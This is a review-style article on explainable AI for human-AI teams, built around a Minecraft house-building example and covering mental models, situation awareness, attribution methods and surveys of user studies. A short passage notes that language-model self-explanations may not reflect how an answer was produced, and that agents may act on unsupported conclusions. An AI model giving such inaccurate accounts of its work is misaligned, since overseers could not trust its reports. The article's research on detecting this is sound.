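# Explainable AI and Human Understanding of AI Teammates

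## What an explanation is meant to do in a human-AI team

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that explain to people what an AI system does or why. Most XAI research concerns machine-learning systems, which often perform well but are opaque to their users. One of the field's main promises is that explanations will help people learn how such a system behaves and so work with it better.

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) created a small example of such work in the video game Minecraft. A person must build a four-level house from 89 pieces, including two kinds of plank, two kinds of stone, stairs, doors and fencing. An AI partner moves around the same plot and can chop wood, mine stone and craft planks, sticks and tools, but it cannot place blocks. It leaves its surplus in a chest that both can open. The person cannot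 send it messages but can see the game from its point of view in a corner of the screen.

Suppose the builder is halfway up a wall and running short of cobblestone. Whether to mine more or wait depends on whether the partner is about to bring some, and the wrong choice wastes time. To choose well, the builder has to know what the partner is doing, what it can do, and what it responds to. The last is the hard part because the partner, a program, classifies what the builder is doing, such as building or chopping, and picks its next job partly on that basis. A builder who leaves the wall to go mining may therefore change what the partner does next. Its rule for choosing jobs also changes over the five phases of building the house.

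### Mental models and situation awareness

The builder needs a mental model, an internal picture of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explanation, a good mental model also includes the system's limits and the conditions under which it stops working.

A shared mental model exists when team members have compatible expectations about the task, the roles and each other. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) reviews the research on human teams that the idea comes from. The central hypothesis of that research is that people who picture the job alike can anticipate each other's needs and so coordinate better. Agreement is different from accuracy, and some tasks need both. Two people passing in a corridor need only agree on which side to take, but a crew that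 agrees on the wrong flight characteristics for its aircraft is in danger. In the house-building team, the AI's half of the shared model is little more than a guess at which kind of job the person is doing.

Situation awareness is more short-lived than a mental model, which sits in long-term memory and lasts from one game to the next. It is the person's understanding of the present moment, formed with the model's help. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening (level 1), comprehending it (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). A builder at level 1 sees that the chest is almost out of wood. At level 2, the builder understands that this is why the partner is chopping, and at level 3, expects the partner to switch to gathering stone once the chest is full.

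The builder can do all this without knowing how the program is written. The partner's rule is a pair of small decision trees, charts of conditions that branch towards an action. A builder who had only noticed that stone tends to arrive during wall-building could plan about as well, as long as the pattern held. Useful mental models often don't match how a system works. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than they need to. They misunderstand the machine but still get the right sums. The same review reports that researchers who studied expert controllers of technical systems inferred mental models that differed systematically from how the systems actually worked. Most researchers in this field therefore prefer to judge a mental model by the expectations it produces.

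Knowing some of an AI's inner workings may still help. The workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) cites older experiments in which understanding a device's inner mechanisms improved people's performance and learning. It also gives a current example, in which a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to leave out. The agent can read them, and the programmer may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company. The programmer could be wrong about nearly everything else inside the agent without harm, so the internals worth explaining seem to be the ones that would change a prediction the person is going to act on.

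### Advisers and teammates

A good deal of research on explanation has studied a simpler arrangement than the house example, in which an AI adviser recommends and the person decides. An AI teammate takes its own actions towards a goal it shares with the person. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned its programme on explainable AI around cases close to both. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis system and must decide which to pursue. It also describes an operator (a person who supervises, directs or works alongside an AI system) who sends autonomous vehicles on missions. The operator gets the explanation in a review after the mission and has time to read it, which the builder does not.

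Findings about advisers may not carry over to teammates, mostly for reasons to do with time. A person can weigh an adviser's recommendation and, if the explanation is unconvincing, reject it before anything happens. A teammate instead takes many actions in succession. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Someone who reads an explanation of each action may therefore still struggle to see the larger plan.

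Each of those actions also changes the situation. Once the partner has chopped the wood, the wood is in the chest, and both teammates base their next decisions on that. Paleja and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier studies of recommenders because their AI "actively shapes the world". The person also has to follow all this while busy with something else, so reading about the partner takes time away from work on the wall.

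Overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong, also differs between advisers and teammates. A person overrelies on an adviser by approving a bad recommendation, but overreliance on a teammate often means never looking at a wrong action, because nothing called for a decision. A study of advisers could therefore overstate how much explanations would help someone who is busy with other work. It could also miss how much people learn about a teammate by watching it work.

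### Predictable machines and the DARPA programme

The demand for predictable machines predates the current wave of explainable AI and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argued that people doing closely linked work can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what the others will do. Their evidence came partly from aviation. Flight management systems, the most advanced automation in an airliner's cockpit, sometimes left pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation could also compensate for ice on a wing without visible signs until it neared its limits and an unprepared crew had to take over. Klein and colleagues wanted agents to make their status, intentions and upcoming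 actions obvious to the people around them. They also noted that adapting to its user may, ironically, make an agent harder to predict.

Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work jointly with people, organised such requirements under three terms:

- Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to others.
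- Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to take direction from them.

An explanation contributes most plainly to the first of these, which is meant to improve the second. Johnson and colleagues asked designers to provide enough of all three to support the particular ways team members depend on each other, rather than to maximise any of them, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

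DARPA made users' understanding an explicit research goal in its four-year XAI programme, launched in May 2017. The agency defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The programme aimed to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners, according to DARPA's public description, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven teams worked on explainable models and interfaces for presenting explanations, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation.

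Gunning and Aha insist that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works. The programme's measures included how well users could predict the system's decisions in new situations, as well as satisfaction, task performance and appropriate trust. Its evaluation plan compared people using a system with full, partial or no explanations. It also included, as a baseline, an up-to-date system that could not produce explanations.

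### From explanation to performance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by the psychology team's Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and colleagues, sets out the reasoning behind such programmes. In their account, explanations that are good and that satisfy users should enable them to develop a good mental model, which should in turn enable them to trust the AI appropriately and perform well with it. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what drives the AI's behaviour. The full assumption is that a faithful explanation leads to an accurate mental model, which leads to appropriate reliance and so to better team performance.

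Hoffman and colleagues offered their version as a hypothesis, and each link in it can fail separately. An explanation can be clear and satisfying but false. If the screen gives an empty chest as the reason the partner is mining, but the partner actually started because the builder began crafting, the builder will form a neat but mistaken model of the partner. A faithful explanation may do little better if it includes too much detail or leaves too many questions unanswered. Hoffman and colleagues add that explanations can suppress curiosity, and so reinforce a flawed model that the person might otherwise have questioned.

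A person can have an accurate model of an AI system and still rely on it too much or too little. A good explanation should sometimes lead people to rely on the system less, and *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that explanations should increase trust only where the trust is justified. Trust can also change for other reasons. The same work cites research by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which errors lowered people's trust without affecting overall performance.

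A person can perform a task well without understanding it well, or the reverse. Hoffman and colleagues cite a simulated industrial process that people could control well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Conversely, a builder may understand an AI partner perfectly but have lost several minutes learning how it works. Gunning and Aha allow for a similar possibility when they write that a user's mental model may raise or lower task performance. Building a house faster is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood the AI better, and higher trust is weak evidence of better understanding or better performance.

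### How researchers measure understanding

No one can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people predict, do or report. In forward simulation, a person predicts the AI's output on a new input. In Gyevnar and Towers' formal version, an agent's policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state of the world s, and the person has to name π(s) after seeing s and an explanation E. Paleja and colleagues asked a question of this type about the house, in which people predicted what the robot would do after finishing its present job if the human repeated the current action. The options included chopping birch and mining cobblestone. Such questions are easy to score, but people can guess the answer when there are few options. The explanation also cannot mention the next action without giving the answer away, which is awkward in teamwork because the next action may be just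 what the person needs to know.

Counterfactual simulation tests whether an observer can predict how the AI's output would change if the input were altered. In the same notation, the person looks for a changed state s′ in which π(s′) differs from π(s) or equals some chosen action. In one question about the house, the player wants the robot to mine cobblestone and has to say what must be true for that to happen. One possible answer is that the robot has a pickaxe while the human is crafting. This ability is useful in a team because a player who can answer such a question can steer the robot.

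Researchers can also question people during the task. In the standard method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, they pause a simulation at a random moment, blank the screen and quiz the person. For the house, a level 1 question is how much wood the chest holds. A level 2 question is whether the robot takes that wood into account in its decisions, and level 3 questions call for predictions like those above. Pausing shows what the person has in mind while working, which a quiz afterwards might miss. But it is intrusive enough to harm performance, so Paleja and colleagues measured awareness and team performance in separate studies.

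In a fourth method, which psychologists call teach-back, the person describes the rule in words. A builder might write, "It keeps the chest stocked with wood and goes for stone once I start on the walls," and the researcher would compare that with the actual rule. To score longer answers, Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an expert's explanation into separate claims and counting how many appear in the user's. Their sample explanation of a car's cruise control contains six claims.

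Self-report is the easiest measure to collect. Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." It measures perceived understanding, or how well people say they understand a system, which can differ from how well they predict what the system will do. People sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, and having to explain how a system works can correct this mistake. Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings are useful for learning what people prefer, but they object that researchers often declare an explanation successful on ratings alone.

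Even the more demanding tests can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and they advise using more than one method. Sanchez and colleagues doubt that results from interviews, drawings and prediction tests are readily comparable, because each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Asking a question also affects what people notice. A builder who has just answered a question about whether the partner reacts to crafting will probably start watching for it.

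## The kinds of explanation given to operators

The AI partner in the house-building game chooses its jobs with small decision trees, so the simplest way to explain it is to show the builder the trees. Most modern AI systems are harder to read. A deep neural network computes its outputs through layers of arithmetic on a very large number of learned values, so people usually need a separate method to explain it.

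### Ways of sorting explanations

Researchers distinguish explanations built into a model from those produced afterwards. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) classes decision trees and regression models as inherently interpretable, meaning that people can follow them to some extent without further explanation. Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained. Some need access to the model's internals, but model-agnostic methods only need to feed the model inputs and record its outputs, so they work on almost any system.

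A built-in explanation is faithful because it is the model itself, but it may still be unreadable. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, separate faithfulness from explicitness, which is how readily the intended user understands an explanation. A decision tree with thousands of rules is faithful but not explicit. A post-hoc explanation can be far shorter than the model it describes, but only by leaving things out, and the operator usually cannot see what is missing. Rosenfeld and Richardson also distinguish justification, which is an argument that a decision is correct. A justification need not reflect how the system reached the decision.

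Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as "I am chopping now because the chest is nearly empty". A global explanation accounts for the system's behaviour in general, such as "I chop whenever the chest is nearly empty and you are building". Someone who has only the local explanation has to guess which other situations it applies to.

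Several forms of explanation are common:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output.
- Rules and trees list the conditions that lead to each output.
- Examples are known cases that resemble the present one.
- A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have altered the output.
- A concept-based explanation describes the decision through ideas that people already have names for, such as stripes in a photograph of a zebra.

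Finally, explanations differ in which of the operator's questions they answer: what is the system doing, why, why not something else, what if the situation were different, and what next? Operators who ask "why" are often also asking "why not something else". Rosenfeld and Richardson cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that an explanation always answers a question that compares two or more possibilities. A builder who asks why the partner is chopping may mean "rather than mining" or "rather than helping me", and the two questions need different answers.

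An explanation's form only partly determines which of these questions it can answer. A builder who has the partner's decision tree and can see the current situation can work out answers to most of them, whereas a feature attribution mainly answers "why". The same form can also be presented in different ways, so an attribution could reach an operator as a bar chart or a spoken sentence. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) separates the method that extracts information from a model, the explanation that puts it into words or pictures, and the interface that fits the explanation to a particular job.

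Users also have questions outside these categories. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) presents a bank of 112 questions meant to cover what domain experts, data analysts and data scientists need to know. The paper reports that most methods explain a model's outputs but neglect matters such as its quality and the data behind it.

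### How the main forms are produced

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, counted over 100 explanation methods in 30 surveys, but about 82% appeared in fewer than five surveys. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions.

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain why a classifier labelled an email as spam, LIME makes many altered copies of the email, for example by deleting words, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original:

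g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

Here each z is 1 if its word is present and 0 if absent, and g approximates the classifier's output. The words with the largest coefficients w are the explanation. The linear model is a local surrogate, a simple stand-in meant to be accurate only near this one email.

Because the copies are a random sample, two runs on the same email can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty and warns that it can cast doubt on both the explanation and the model. If the reasons on the screen change while an AI teammate's behaviour stays the same, the operator may mistake the noise for a change in the teammate.

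SHAP, or Shapley Additive Explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing the winnings of a team. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the analogy: each feature is a player, the prediction is the payout, and the method shares out the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

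φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S have their actual values and the rest take baseline values. The last bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A Shapley value is thus the feature's average contribution over all these orders.

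Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one additive attribution has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the values add up to the difference being explained. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that a feature's value cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every set. Calculating the exact values takes a lot of computation, since a model with 30 features has over a billion sets of features to evaluate. Kernel SHAP, which combines Shapley values with LIME's linear model, needs less computation because it approximates the values by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear.

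Sovrano and colleagues rated the popular explanation methods from 1 to 5. They gave exact SHAP values a 5 both for including only features that influence the output and for leaving out only features that do not. LIME got a 2 on both and a 1 for stability. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the three researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

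A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to an input x that flips the output of the model f:

find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a model that classes a patient as at high risk of a heart attack from features such as weight, blood pressure and age. The search would look for changes that move the patient into the low-risk class. The result depends heavily on how the designer measures closeness, such as how many kilograms count as much as ten points of blood pressure. The designer also has to rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. The counterfactual method DiCE returns several different answers, which gives a fuller picture of the model. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE a 5 for including only features that matter but rated its stability very low, because the search starts from random points and may end in different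 places.

Rules and decision trees can explain an opaque model if they are trained to imitate it. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a case in which researchers used a deep neural network to train a decision tree, which was easier to understand but performed less well. A method called Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's current output, whatever values the other features take. Example-based methods select a small set of training cases that represent the data, or that resemble the case being explained, and leave the user to spot the similarity. In one concept-based method, the user supplies pictures of a concept such as stripes, and the method estimates how much stripes matter to the network's decision that an animal is a zebra. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, are closely related to feature attributions.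 Rosenfeld and Richardson object that such maps show where the important part of the image is without explaining the model's logic.

### One agent explained four ways

Suppose an agent fetches wood only if the stock is low and the human is building. Its output is 1 when it fetches wood and 0 when it does not. Both conditions are now true, so the output is 1. In the baseline, neither condition is true and the output is 0. SHAP therefore divides a difference of 1 between the two conditions.

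With two features there are only two joining orders. If low stock comes first, the output stays at 0, so low stock contributes nothing. If it comes second, when the human is already building, the output rises from 0 to 1. The average is

φ(low stock) = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½

and the same sum for building also gives ½. Now take a second agent that fetches wood if the stock is low or the human is building. Here low stock raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second:

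φ(low stock) = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

Building again gets ½ as well. An operator would see the same two bars on the screen for both agents, although they behave differently in half of the possible situations:

| Stock low? | Human building? | AND agent | OR agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fetches wood | Fetches wood |
| Yes | No | Does not fetch | Fetches wood |
| No | Yes | Does not fetch | Fetches wood |
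| No | No | Does not fetch | Does not fetch |

The two middle rows matter in practice because a builder who stops to plan the next floor while the stock is low needs to know whether wood will keep coming. The attribution is exact and correctly identifies both conditions as relevant, but the builder cannot tell from it whether more wood will come.

A different baseline helps a little. If the baseline is the average over all four situations, each equally likely, the values become 3/8 each for the AND agent and 1/8 each for the OR agent. To get from those numbers back to the rule, however, the operator would have to know how the baseline works and do some algebra. LIME can run into the same difficulty. A linear model that gives all four situations equal weight has coefficients of ½ under both rules, and only its constant term differs. (Giving nearby situations more weight, as LIME normally does,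 makes the coefficients differ too.)

The rules differ in their interaction, the effect of the two conditions together beyond the sum of their separate effects, which is +1 for the AND agent and −1 for the OR agent. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* describes an extension, Tree SHAP, that estimates such interactions for tree-based models. An operator would still need to learn what a negative interaction means.

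A decision tree of the AND agent first tests whether the stock is low and, if it is, whether the human is building. The agent fetches wood only if both are true. The operator can use the tree to predict all four rows of the table and to steer the agent, for example by starting to build when wood is needed. The tree works so well partly because the agent has only two conditions, and a tree for an agent with forty would be too large for anyone to read during a game.

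A counterfactual for the AND agent might be, "If you had not been building, I would not have fetched wood." From this the operator learns what the agent does when the stock is low and the human is idle, but needs a second counterfactual to learn what it does when the stock is full and the human is building. No single change flips the OR agent's output, so the search has to change both conditions. An operator who knows that the method always returns the smallest change can infer that either condition alone is enough, but one who doesn't might wrongly conclude that the agent fetches wood only when both conditions hold.

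The status message "Fetching wood" is the same for both agents. It lets the operator predict that wood will soon arrive, but not when the agent will start or stop fetching. The message takes only a second to read, though, and stays correct however complicated the agent's rule becomes. Someone who sees it appear and disappear over a long game, and remembers what they were doing each time, might work out the rule without any other explanation.

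### Explanations for agents that act over time

LIME and SHAP were made for systems that turn one input into one output, so agents that take many actions in sequence need other kinds of explanation.

A status explanation is a short statement of what an agent is doing or intends to do now. Agents that choose their actions by reasoning explicitly from beliefs and goals can easily add a reason, such as "The chest is nearly empty, and I want to keep it stocked." An agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error has no explicit goals to report. Its designer would have to build a separate component to supply reasons, and those reasons might not match how the agent actually chose its actions.

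Planning systems work out a sequence of actions before acting, and they can answer "what next" by showing the operator that sequence, for as long as the agent keeps to the plan. They can also handle "why not" questions well. If the operator asks why a delivery robot did not take the northern road, the planner can add that road as a requirement, plan again, and show that the new route is slower or impossible. Other systems look for where the operator's understanding of the task differs from the planner's model, and explain only that difference. For example, they might tell the operator that a bridge is closed if the operator does not know this.

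A policy explanation gives the rule by which an agent chooses its actions across situations. The decision tree above is an example. When the rule is too large to print, one option is to let the operator ask when the agent takes a given action ("When do you chop wood?") or what it does in a given situation ("What do you do when the chest is full?"). Another is to show selected clips of the agent at work. One way to select them is to find the states with the largest gap between the expected values of the best and worst actions, where the decision matters most, and show what happened next. The operator sees how the agent behaves at critical moments but has to generalise from a few clips, and may learn little about its routine behaviour.

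Reward decomposition suits agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the reward has several sources, the agent can keep a separate estimate for each, so that

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a)

Suppose chopping scores 6 for stocking the chest, 2 for helping the builder and −1 for travel, a total of 7. Mining scores 3, 6 and −3, a total of 6. The agent chops, and the breakdown shows the operator that mining would have helped the builder more but scored lower on stocking the chest and travel. It also shows that the choice was close, so a slightly fuller chest might reverse it. But the numbers are estimates of future reward, and an operator may find it hard to judge how large a change in the world one point represents.

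Language models can produce a self-explanation, which is their own account in words of why they gave an answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to get, since the operator only has to ask, and it can take any of the forms above. But the model generates the account the same way it generates any other text, and the account may not match the process behind the answer. Whether such accounts help people predict what a model will do has to be tested by experiment.

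Agents built on language models also leave records of what they did: web searches, calculations, files opened, results returned. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that turns such a record, or execution trace, into a structured report and a short narrative for ordinary users. It first breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement at each step, it then records three yes-or-no facts:

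- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support it
- whether information returned by a tool supports it

A language model generates these entries, each with a pointer to a place in the trace, and ordinary program code rejects any entry whose pointer is invalid.

The three facts can combine in eight ways, four of which are mismatches between behaviour and evidence. If an agent proceeds as though it has found a company's founding date when nothing in the trace supports one, the report labels that requirement "ungrounded". If a search result contains the date but the agent carries on as though it were still missing, the label is "missed external evidence". A second language-model step then writes the narrative from the report alone. An operator who reads it can see where the agent acted on too little information, which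 a fluent summary might conceal.

Vineis and colleagues tested the system on 548 traces of agents answering research questions. A human annotator built reference reports for 32 of these directly from the traces. The system's reports recovered 0.816 of the reference entries on average, compared with 0.061 when the same language model filled in the same form from a single prompt. One wrong detail was enough to fail an entry, so the scoring probably exaggerates how poor the single-prompt reports were. Human raters judged the narratives as explanations and rated 97% of the full system's positively overall, compared with 31% of those from a model that simply summarised the trace.

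The comparison shows that asking a language model to summarise a long record is an unreliable way to find out what happened in it. However, the system can explain only what the log contains. Its score was lowest, at 0.644, on eight traces from an agent whose published records contain no explicit calls to outside tools. Even a report that matches the trace perfectly may not be faithful to the causes of the agent's choices, because those lie inside the language model and the trace records only what the agent did and wrote. Vineis and colleagues asked people to rate the narratives but did not test whether readers could predict the agent's next move. The method also works after the fact, so it is better suited to reviewing a finished mission than to helping a builder who is partway through a wall.

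### Sorting explanations by what the operator needs

The categories so far describe how an explanation comes about. Human factors researchers have instead started from what the operator needs to know, using Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a model called SAT that divides the information an interface should disclose about an agent into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty involved.

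One example is an interface for a single operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles. At level 1, the screen shows the current goal and each vehicle's role and fuel. At level 2, the size and opacity of each vehicle's icon represent its time to target and capabilities. This helps explain why the planner did not send the nearest vehicle, because the operator can see at a glance that it lacks the right equipment. At level 3, the screen shows how long the plan will take and how likely it is to succeed. In another example, a ground robot accompanies a squad of soldiers. Icons on a map mark places where the robot needs more information, such as the strength of a radio signal, and hazards, such as rough terrain where it might overheat.

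In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues allow an interface to show a higher level without the lower ones. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the reasoning. More disclosure also gives the operator more to read, so workload tends to rise unless the design compensates. Experiments have since compared displays that disclose different levels. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, extends the model to transparency in both directions, on the grounds that an agent teammate also needs information about the human.

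Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, applied the same three levels to explainable AI in general, including classifiers and other systems that take no actions of their own. They added guidance on workload, which bears on how much to explain and how often, and on matching trust to what the system can do. The two schemes look alike but draw their boundaries in different places:

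| Level | SAT model | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | What the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its actions and the constraints it considers | Why it did this, and what that means in terms of its goals |
| 3 | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty | What it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would change the outcome |

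LIME and SHAP belong at level 2 of SAFE-AI, and counterfactuals mostly at level 3. In a worked example for the framework, a rover looks for water on another planet. An engineer who monitors the rover's health needs to know its battery level (level 1), how much power the next leg requires (level 2) and whether enough will remain for the scientific work at the end of it (level 3). A scientist on the mission needs to know how the rover has classified a rock, which features led to that classification, and whether different lighting would change it. A designer draws up such lists by working through each person's goals, the decisions those goals require and the information each decision depends on.

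The lists can also supply the questions for the pause-and-quiz test of situation awareness. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports a study of this kind, in which 100 online participants answered questions about replays of a car driving on public roads in Las Vegas.

Comparing results by level is risky because the schemes define the levels differently. "I will mine stone next" is an intention, so it falls under level 1 of the SAT model, but it falls under level 3 of SAFE-AI because it concerns what the agent will do next. Paleja and colleagues use level 1 for explanations of the current state of the world, such as the contents of the chest, which need not mention the agent. For self-driving cars, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) puts the car's chosen action at level 1, the reason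 for it at level 2 and what the car would do if the scene changed at level 3. Two experiments could both report a benefit from "level 3 information" even though one group saw a probability of success and the other saw counterfactuals.

Rosenfeld and Richardson organise the subject around five questions: why, who, what, when and how. They consider "why" the most important, and answer it by grading explanations as unhelpful, beneficial or critical. They argue that a robot under full remote control needs no explanation, and that a fully autonomous one may not need one either, particularly if its reasons are obvious. Explanations become critical when the agent helps a person who makes the final decision, as in medical diagnosis. This grading fits advisers better than teammates, since the builder never has to approve the partner's actions but still needs to predict them.

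Under "who", they distinguish regular users, expert users and outside bodies such as regulators. An expert investigating a system may spend hours on an explanation that would overwhelm someone using it. "What" covers the methods of producing explanations, and they rank interpretable models highest for faithfulness and explicitness together. "When" can mean before, during or after the task, and this timing limits which methods are suitable. Most post-hoc methods are poorly suited to proving to a regulator, before a system acts, that it will treat people fairly, because their logic may differ from the system's.

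"How" refers to evaluation. Rosenfeld and Richardson propose scoring the system's performance, the quality of the explanation and the effect on the user separately, then combining the scores into an overall utility. They multiply each goal's grade by a weight for its importance, then multiply the results together. A system that fails completely on one essential goal, such as fairness, therefore scores zero overall. But because everything is multiplied, the weights scale the total by the same factor for every system with the same goals and cannot change their ranking. A designer who cares twice as much about faithfulness as about speed would get the same ranking as one with the opposite priorities. Assigning the grades is a harder problem. Rosenfeld and Richardson acknowledge that accuracy has standard measures and that usability research offers some for the effect on users, but that faithfulness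 and explicitness have no accepted scale.

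## What surveys and meta-analyses of explainable AI report

Rosenfeld and Richardson's scoring scheme requires a measurement of what an explanation does for its user. Most XAI researchers don't measure this, and the rest measure different things, so reviews of the field vary in how much they can show about users' understanding.

Catalogues of methods list the available techniques but do not show whether anyone learns from them. Reviews of evaluation practice count how many papers tested explanations on people, but they may treat a paper that asked people which picture they liked the same as one that asked them to predict the model's output. Reviews of user studies are more informative because they can separate what people said they understood from what they got right. Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments to give the best estimate of an effect's size, but they need enough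 experiments that measured the same outcome in comparable ways. For XAI, that outcome has mainly been the quality of people's decisions.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on XAI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those papers, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

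The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word like "human" or "user" close to a word like "experiment", "test" or "interview", but the list did not include "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 200 participants". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched for "user study" and "participant" and found 97 suitable papers at just nine conferences over five years. Suh and colleagues found only 31 more than that in a decade of the whole literature. But they point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

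Surveys of smaller samples report higher rates of user testing. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five tested explanations on users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. In another survey they cite, 17 of 25 papers on explaining agents that learn from rewards included no user testing. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

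Even papers that test explanations on people may reveal little about understanding. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many tested only whether people found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse one. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a more careful survey, in which 148 people chose the best of several explanations of how a neural network had recognised an animal in a photograph. Such a survey can show which explanations people prefer, but not whether those explanations would help anyone predict the network's answer to the next photograph.

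The research is also spread thinly over many methods. Sovrano and colleagues counted more than 100 methods across 30 surveys, and 91% of the methods appeared in fewer than ten surveys. They counted only model-agnostic methods, so the whole field is even more scattered. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners, who together had used 16 techniques for feature attribution alone. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Only four had run a user study. About three quarters said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

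### What 97 user studies found

Rong and colleagues looked for papers that matched at least one keyword about explanation and one about user studies. They kept those that assessed an explainable model or technique with people. They sorted the outcomes into four groups: trust, understanding, usability and human-AI performance. Usability includes workload, satisfaction and whether people can spot a model's faults.

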